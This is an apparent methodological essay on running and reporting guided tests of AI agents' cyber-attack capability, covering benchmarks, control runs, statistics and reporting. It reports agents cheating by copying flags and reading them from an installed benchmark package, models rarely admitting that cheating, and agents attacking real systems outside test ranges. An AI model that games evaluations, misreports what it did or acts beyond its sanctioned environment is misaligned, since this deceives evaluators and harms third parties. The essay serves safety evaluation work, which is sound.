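Rankings in real tests change with guidance. In Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags unguided, GPT-4o found the most with subtask questions, and o1-preview answered the most questions. This is weak evidence of a true reversal because each model had one attempt per task, and Claude led GPT-4o by only two tasks unguided and trailed it by one with the questions.

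A larger change appears in the web track of AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the 110 flaws each system exploited in at least one of three attempts. Without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 29 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20. When given the location and type of each flaw, DeepSeek exploited 48 and Claude 42, which moved DeepSeek from fourth place to a tie for first. But Claude still exploited more flaws per attempt on average, both with and without the hints. DeepSeek overtook Claude only because its three attempts together covered a wider range of flaws, so the ranking depended on the metric as well as the hints.

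Each of these comparisons involves only one form of guidance. A short search found no study that ran two of the four forms on the same tasks with the same agents. PentestEval comes close because it tests individual stages and also runs a pipeline that received the experts' decisions, but most of its stage scores aren't success rates, so they don't show which kind of help improved results more. OpenAI's plan and solver-code conditions don't count as two forms, because solver code extends a plan.

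Happe, Kaplan and Cito's *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) compares two kinds of hint. Its agents start with an ordinary account on one of 12 Linux machines, each with a single flaw, and try to gain administrator rights. In one condition, the prompt includes a hint that the researchers wrote for that machine. In another, the software runs a standard scanning script and a language model turns the output into hints. Any attacker could run the script, but writing the first kind of hint requires knowing the flaw. A difference in scores between these conditions would therefore partly reflect how much an attacker needs to know beforehand.

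In the same study's human comparison, a professional tester solved nine of the 12 machines, with about five minutes for each. The researchers then gave the tester hints for the three machines the tester had not solved, and the total rose to 11. The hints probably helped, but some of the improvement could have come from having a second attempt at those machines.

Differences in benchmarks also make results hard to compare. He et al. conclude that this is why the gains of agents built for particular kinds of attack are hard to compare.

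### When two scores can be ordered

If two conditions have the same budget, metric and scaffold, and the second includes all the information and state of the first plus something more, an evaluator has good reason to expect a score at least as high under the second, because the agent could in principle ignore additions that don't help.

The hint levels in AgentCyberRange satisfy this condition, as do the two prompts in *AgentLSD* (2026), a test that plants deceptions in capture-the-flag challenges. The default prompt describes the task, and the "methodical" prompt adds a structured workflow and a list of common kinds of flaw. But the methodical prompt gives no facts about the particular challenge, so the condition can't be used to rank it against a hint that names a location without giving this general advice.

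For most pairs of the four forms, a score under one cannot stand in for a score under the other because each form gives the agent something the other lacks. A plan gives the route without any credentials, and a restart gives credentials without the rest of the route. A restarted agent does have everything an agent starting from the beginning has, provided the evaluator leaves the original access in place. But it lacks the memory of earlier work that an agent would have if it had reached the same stage by itself.

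#### Budget

Cybench's subtask mode adds questions to the task but gives the agent only five turns for each, so it can't spend ten turns on the final exploit, as an unguided agent can. Three of the eight models found one flag fewer with the questions than without them. The turn limit could account for some of that, although a difference of one task could easily be luck.

Even when budgets are equal, the value of guidance can depend on their size. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent with built-in guidance about which attacks to pursue. The guidance reduced the number of rounds the agent needed on successful tasks but didn't change which tasks it could solve. The success rate would therefore show no benefit under a generous round limit. A tight limit would cut off more of the unguided runs, so the guidance would appear to raise the agent's ability.

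#### Metric

Scores that share a benchmark's name may measure different things. According to *CT0*, the strongest models now solve more than 80% of 33 whole Cybench challenges when they have three attempts and hundreds of interactions per attempt. In its subtask test, which allows one attempt and at most five steps per question, the best model answered 56.1% of 171 questions. The two tests differ in the number of challenges, the number of attempts, the budget and the unit of success, so the lower score does not show that the questions made the benchmark harder.

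The averaging method also affects the score. *CT0* pools all the questions, while Zhang and colleagues calculate a fraction for each task and then average the tasks. If an agent correctly answers both questions on one task and none of the eight on another, its pooled score is 20% and its average over tasks is 50%. The rule for extracting an answer from the model's text can also have a large effect. For one model in *CT0*, the same transcripts yielded four correct answers under one rule and nine under another.

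#### More help and a lower score

Even with the same budget, metric and scaffold, giving an agent more information can lower its score, because agents don't reliably ignore what they don't need. In AgentCyberRange, four of the six systems scored lower on average with a map of the network than without one, although one drop was negligible and others may be due to chance.

Extra guidance could plausibly lower a score by distracting the agent. A map lists subnets to explore, and an agent that scans all of them may have too few steps left for the machines that matter. Extra guidance can also force the agent onto a particular route, as a plan might have done in OpenAI's HTTPS Oracle scenario. So when one kind of guidance includes everything in another, an evaluator can expect the fuller kind to produce the higher score, but the actual scores may not follow that order.

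### Whether one scale of help is enough

Someone deciding whether to release a model could reasonably object that these distinctions are too fine. They could argue that guidance runs along one scale from little help to a lot, and that they only need to know roughly where a test falls on it. They would consider a model dangerous if it succeeds with little help and not dangerous if it fails with a lot, whatever form the help takes.

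Some data support this view. All six systems in AgentCyberRange did better, averaged across attempts, with the most informative hints than with none on both tracks, and GPT-5.5 came first at every hint level. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated gpt-5-thinking-mini's need for considerable help as partial evidence that the model fell below the company's threshold for significant risk.

The four forms of guidance are hard to place on the scale. According to the table, a plan removes more of the planning than a restart does, while a restart takes over all the execution in the earlier stages. Ranking them would require judging how much each part is worth, which depends on the agent. Supplying planning makes agent A five times as likely to succeed but raises agent B's success rate by only 11%. Supplying execution raises A's success rate by 11% and doubles B's, so no single ordering fits both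 agents.

The value of a single hint can vary just as much between agents. *LLMs as Hackers* recounts a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4 exploited 7% of a set of known vulnerabilities without a description of the flaw and 87% with one. None of the other models exploited any, even with the description. Measuring help in bits, as in Google DeepMind's test with expert choices, would give every hint a common unit, but one bit of advice about the route would still be worth much more to A than to B.

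The kind of guidance used in a test can change a risk decision. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any agent that scores above 0.4 with "moderate help". It would restrict only A if that help is a plan, and only B if the help is carrying out the steps for the agent. Which kind of help the company should test with depends partly on what attackers already have. If they can easily get software that carries out the steps, a test with plans alone would clear B, the agent that such software would help most.

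In the model, an agent whose four rates are all higher than another's ranks higher whichever part the evaluator supplies, so the ranking can reverse only if each agent is better than the other at something. The single scale may therefore be good enough for comparing a new model with a much older one, and is least reliable for models of similar overall strength with different weaknesses.

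## Choosing, running and reporting a guided test

A guided test takes more design work than an unguided one and its score is harder to interpret, so it is worth running only when unguided runs don't answer the evaluator's question. With the strongest models, that happens much less often than it did a year ago.

### Whether the agent still needs guidance

Guidance is most informative on tasks that an agent almost never completes alone. The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was such a task for every model until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported that this Anthropic model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts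 and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

By December, the best models no longer needed guidance even on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A guided test could still show where GPT-5.6 Sol gets stuck, but it would be awkward to build because AISI didn't plant a route through the range. An evaluator would have to write the plan or hints from a stronger model's successful run.

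Cybench is also now of limited use for studying top models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score without subtask questions rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some of these results cover only a subset of the tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but few failures remain that subtask questions could help explain.

Older tests are still useful for weaker models. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performs about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Claude Opus 4.5 came out before any model had completed that range. Testers could guide a model like GLM-5.2 to see how it handles the late stages.

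Before adding guidance, the evaluator should try a larger token budget. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. An evaluator who had given the model a hint instead might have concluded that it needed the hint, when more tokens would have been enough.

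If an agent nearly always succeeds, guidance can't raise its success rate much, but it may save time. In its successful runs on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A plan that cut the time to ten hours would matter to an attacker.

### Matching the form to the question

The evaluator should write down the question before choosing the guidance, because each form suits a different one:

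| Question | Guidance | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Where do runs stop, and can the agent do that step when pointed to it? | Milestone scoring first, then subtask questions about that step | The step with and without the question |
| How well does the agent do a late stage? | Milestone restart | Pass rates at that stage across agents or budgets |
| Does the agent fail to find the route or to follow it? | Attack plan, then solver code | Plan against no plan, then code against plan |
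| How much must a helper tell the agent? | Hint ladder | Hints needed at each milestone |

AISI's April result on Cooling Tower shows when a restart is useful. Mythos Preview failed the range because it got stuck in the office network, so the test didn't measure its skills on the industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading the failure as weakness at industrial attacks. Restarting the model at the edge of the industrial network would have measured that skill directly.

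Estimating what a skilled human partner would add is much harder. AISI says a human steering the agent could improve results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Irregular describes GTG-1002, a real hacking campaign in which people used an AI model for much of the work. They chose the targets, made the key decisions and checked the model's output, which sometimes included vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

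A hint ladder covers only part of that help, because it supplies next steps without checking the agent's earlier work. An evaluator could add a second set of fixed messages that tell the agent when a result it has claimed is false. This would still leave out the partner's improvisation, so a direct estimate needs real people. The evaluator would compare experts alone, the agent alone, and experts working with the agent, on the same tasks with the same time limit. Without the experts-alone group, a strong result from experts working with the agent might only reflect the experts' skill.

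### Control runs

A guided score needs an unguided score for comparison, and the two groups of runs should differ only in the guidance. Both need the same metric, number of attempts and total budget, including any turns that come with subtask questions. Cybench's two modes differ in total budget.

The unguided group should get a neutral text of the same length as the guidance, at the same point in the run. If the guidance is an attack plan, the neutral text could accurately describe how the range records commands. A second person should check the neutral text for clues, since even "we log all traffic to the database server" reveals that there is a database server. If the guidance is live hints, the evaluator should randomly assign each stalled run to get either a hint or the neutral text.

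Evaluators should also mix runs from different groups in a random order. AISI's two sets of Mythos Preview results came from different checkpoints with the same model name. If an evaluator ran all the unguided attempts in April and all the guided ones in May, a change of checkpoint could look like an effect of the guidance.

A test that combines two forms of guidance, like a test of two separate hints, needs four groups: one with neither, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

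### A schedule of 100 runs

Suppose an evaluator has an eight-stage range that an agent has never completed. The evaluator wants to know whether a plan would help and whether the answer changes once the agent is past its bottleneck. After ten scouting runs show that most attempts stop at stage 4, the schedule looks like this:

| Part | Starting point | Text | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Beginning | None | 10 |
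| Check of prepared states | Stage 2 | Neutral | 10 |
| Main test | Beginning | Neutral | 20 |
| Main test | Beginning | Plan | 20 |
| Main test | Stage 5 | Neutral | 20 |
| Main test | Stage 5 | Plan | 20 |

Scouting needs only enough runs to find the bottleneck, and ten usually suffice for that. They are too few to measure a success rate, as these 95% confidence intervals (calculated with Wilson's formula, a common choice for small samples) show:

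| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 1 | 2–40% |
| 3 | 11–60% |
| 6 | 31–83% |
| 10 | 72–100% |

So ten failures don't show that an agent almost never succeeds. The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, which had 3 and 6 successes in ten runs each on The Last Ones, also overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that it had improved.

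The evaluator should leave the scouting runs out of the main test's unguided group. The schedule continues only if scouting goes badly, so including those runs would make the unguided rate look lower than it is. The evaluator can compare the ten restarts at stage 2 with the whole runs that reach that stage, but with so few runs, only a large difference will be detectable.

The main test has 20 runs per group because groups of ten would miss too many real differences. If no unguided run succeeds, a guided group of ten needs at least five successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided Fisher's exact test). With 20 runs per group, the guided group also needs five successes, but that is a success rate of 25% instead of 50%.

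Suppose the main test gives these invented results:

| | Neutral text | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Start at the beginning** | 0 of 20 (0–16%) | 1 of 20 (1–24%) |
| **Start at stage 5** | 3 of 20 (5–36%) | 12 of 20 (39–78%) |

The plan raises the success rate by 5 percentage points when the agent starts from the beginning and by 45 points when it starts from stage 5. The difference is 40 points, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 68, so the plan almost certainly helps more once the agent is past stage 4. An evaluator who tested only the plan would have found it nearly useless, while one who tested only the restart would have concluded that the agent was poor at the late stages, when it mostly lacked a plan for them.

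If every run has the same token limit, agents that start at stage 5 have more tokens for the late stages than agents that must complete the earlier stages first. The comparison between the two rows therefore reflects both the later start and the extra tokens. Comparisons within a row don't have this problem.

The cost depends heavily on the model. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 100 full-length runs would cost about $8,500, $4,600 or $119. Time can be a tighter limit than money. At GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, 100 runs in sequence would take almost six months, so the evaluator would need several copies of the range to run them in parallel.

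Some runs may be unnecessary. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise enough. The evaluator should set any such stopping rule before the first run, because stopping when a difference looks large exaggerates it.

### Help that nobody intended

A carefully controlled test can still go wrong if the agent finds help that the evaluator didn't mean to give. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) measured this effect in *CTFusion* by comparing D-CIPHER, an existing agent for capture-the-flag tasks, with a version they made that could search the web. Both attempted 180 problems from 2017 to 2023 competitions, and many of the problems have published solutions. With three attempts per problem, the web version solved 24.07% and the original 12.59%, averaged over three language models.

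The logs of the web version contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a published solution. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it.

Those percentages correspond to 130 and 68 solved problems out of 540 (180 problems for each of three models), a difference of 62. Copying could therefore account for most or all of the gain, but the 71 are attempts, some of which may have failed or been on problems the agent would have solved anyway. The web version also had a different prompt, which instructed the agent to begin by searching for "techniques and solutions". This probably led to more copying than web access alone would have.

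Other evaluators have found much less cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. The rate evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the tools.

Web access can make guidance look less or more effective than it is. If unguided agents can find the published solution, they will do nearly as well as guided ones, and the guidance will appear to make little difference. But a hint that names the flaw also gives agents better search terms. If guided agents then find the solution more often, some of the improvement attributed to the hint will come from the solution.

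Blocking the internet doesn't stop an agent from using a solution the model saw in training, and the log may not show that it did. When Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the problem, the success rate for two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the drop to memorised solutions. That may be right, but the instruction could also have discouraged agents from using ordinary security knowledge, and a difference of 14 problems out of 360 could be chance.

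New problems are a better safeguard. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to enter agents in live competitions, whose solutions nobody has published yet. Agents solved about 6% of the live problems and 14% of old ones. The live competitions were probably somewhat harder, so memorisation may explain only part of the gap. For a cyber range, the evaluator can keep the design private or change names, passwords and routes between versions.

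Internet access also gives agents legitimate help, such as tools to download, so evaluators have differed on whether to allow it. AISI allowed it as standard in its cyber tests until July 2026, when agents in one evaluation acted against systems outside the range. According to OpenAI (2026), nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the connection. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its internet controls before resuming most of its work. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which is another reason not to compare their scores with those from AISI's earlier ranges.

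Evaluators should test that the environment is isolated before the first run. In another incident that OpenAI describes, Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the fictional target's name.

A configuration error can also change the starting point. On Zero Energy, a router fault let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed that the models had in effect started inside, and it will test outside and inside starts separately in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The perfect scores show what the models can do from a favourable position inside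 the network, but not whether they could have broken in.

The evaluator should search the logs for outside addresses, copied flags and files that the agent shouldn't have been able to read. Asking the agent whether it had help isn't enough, because The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admit to cheating. A human should then read a sample of successful runs from each group, since an automated monitor may miss some cases.

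If the search finds a leak, the evaluator should close it and rerun every group. Dropping only the runs that used the leak would bias the score, because agents probably look for answers more often when they are stuck.

### Refusals and broken runs

Some runs end without testing the agent's skill, and the rules for counting them can change a result as much as the guidance does. The evaluator should set those rules in advance and apply them to every group.

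How to count a refusal depends on what the test measures. If it measures what people could do with the public version of a model, a refusal is a failure, because an attacker would face it too. If it measures the skill the model would have without safeguards, refusals hide some of that skill. AISI deals with this by testing models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Evaluators who can't disable the safeguards should report refusals separately. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 20 runs and refuses in 6. Its score is 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the refused runs had gone ahead, the score could have been from 35% to 65%. Guidance can also change how often a model refuses, since a hint about stealing a password may trigger a refusal that a vaguer goal would not. A report should give the number of refusals in each group.

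A run counts as broken only if something outside the agent's control stopped it, such as a power cut or a crashed server. The evaluator should replace that run and report the interruption. Mathur's article gives an example from Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem. Because the article reports the broken run, readers can also count it as a failure, which gives GPT-6 Astra 11 of 12.

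Crashes that the agent causes should count as failures, because handling programs without getting stuck is part of the work. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, 870 of 3,024 attempts ended as "suspended", typically because the agent opened an interactive program it couldn't leave or wrote a script that never finished. The agents succeeded in 158 attempts, or 5.2%. Leaving out the suspended attempts would raise the success rate to 7.3%.

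Some crashes are hard to classify, because a server may fail when the agent sends it an unusual request or when the evaluator has configured it badly. Someone who doesn't know which group the run belonged to should read the log up to the crash and decide which happened. If several runs crash at the same step, the evaluator should check that the reference solution still works at that step.

### What a report has to state

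A reader needs these details to interpret a guided score:

- The exact text of the guidance and of the neutral message.
- When the agent received it: at the start, after a set number of steps without progress, or on request. For live hints, the report should say which ones each run received.
- The starting state, including the machines and credentials the agent held, its tools, and whether it had internet access.
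- The memory carried over from earlier stages: none, a written summary or a full history. If there was a summary, the report should say who or what wrote it.
- The budget in tokens, steps and time, with any extra that came with the guidance.
- The metric, the number of runs in each group, and the numbers of refusals and replaced runs. Counts such as "3 of 10" are better than percentages alone because readers can calculate the uncertainty.
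- Who wrote the guidance and what they had seen. Hints written after reading one agent's failed runs will suit that agent better than others.

AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones is a good example of how to report runs and budgets, because its caption gives the number of runs for each model at each token limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so readers can tell that its curve is less certain above 10 million tokens.

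Future models may train on the exact guidance if an evaluator publishes it. Irregular keeps its test designs private for this reason. An evaluator who does the same can describe what each hint gives away, let an outside reviewer read the full text, and publish that text after retiring the range.

### A badly reported result

Consider an invented claim: "With light expert guidance, our agent completed 80% of a realistic corporate attack, compared with 20% unaided."

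The 80% in the claim could mean that the agent reached the goal in 80% of runs, or that it completed 80% of the steps in an average run or in its best one. An agent that completes 80% of the steps in every run may never reach the goal.

"Light expert guidance" is just as unclear. If the experts started the agent halfway through the attack and counted the skipped steps as complete, much of the improvement would be their own work. If they gave it a plan, the result might show that the agent had trouble finding the route, but only if the plan didn't also name the flaws. The experts may also have written their hints after watching this agent fail, and those hints might help other agents less.

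The guidance may not have caused the improvement. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 79% chance of at least one success in seven. If the evaluator allowed one unaided attempt and seven guided ones, useless guidance would produce almost the same figures. A larger token budget in the guided runs could have a similar effect.

The groups may also have been very small. Suppose the percentages mean that 4 of 5 guided runs and 1 of 5 unaided runs succeeded. If guidance made no difference and five of the ten runs succeeded, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 21% of the time.

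So a reader can't conclude that the guidance worked, that planning was the agent's weakness, or that a human partner would raise its success rate to 80%. The reader also can't rank the agent against one that scored 60% in someone else's guided test.

Using the invented results from the 100-run schedule, a usable report might say:

> The agent started at stage 5 of 8 with administrator access to two machines, a factual summary of that access, and no memory of earlier stages. It reached the goal in 12 of 20 runs with a 150-word plan and in 3 of 20 with a neutral text of equal length. In both cases, the agent received the text at the start of the run. Each run had one attempt, a limit of 100 million tokens and no internet access. The range's designer wrote the plan before any agent had attempted the range. No run ended in a refusal, and we replaced one run after a server failure. The appendix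 gives both texts and the summary in full.
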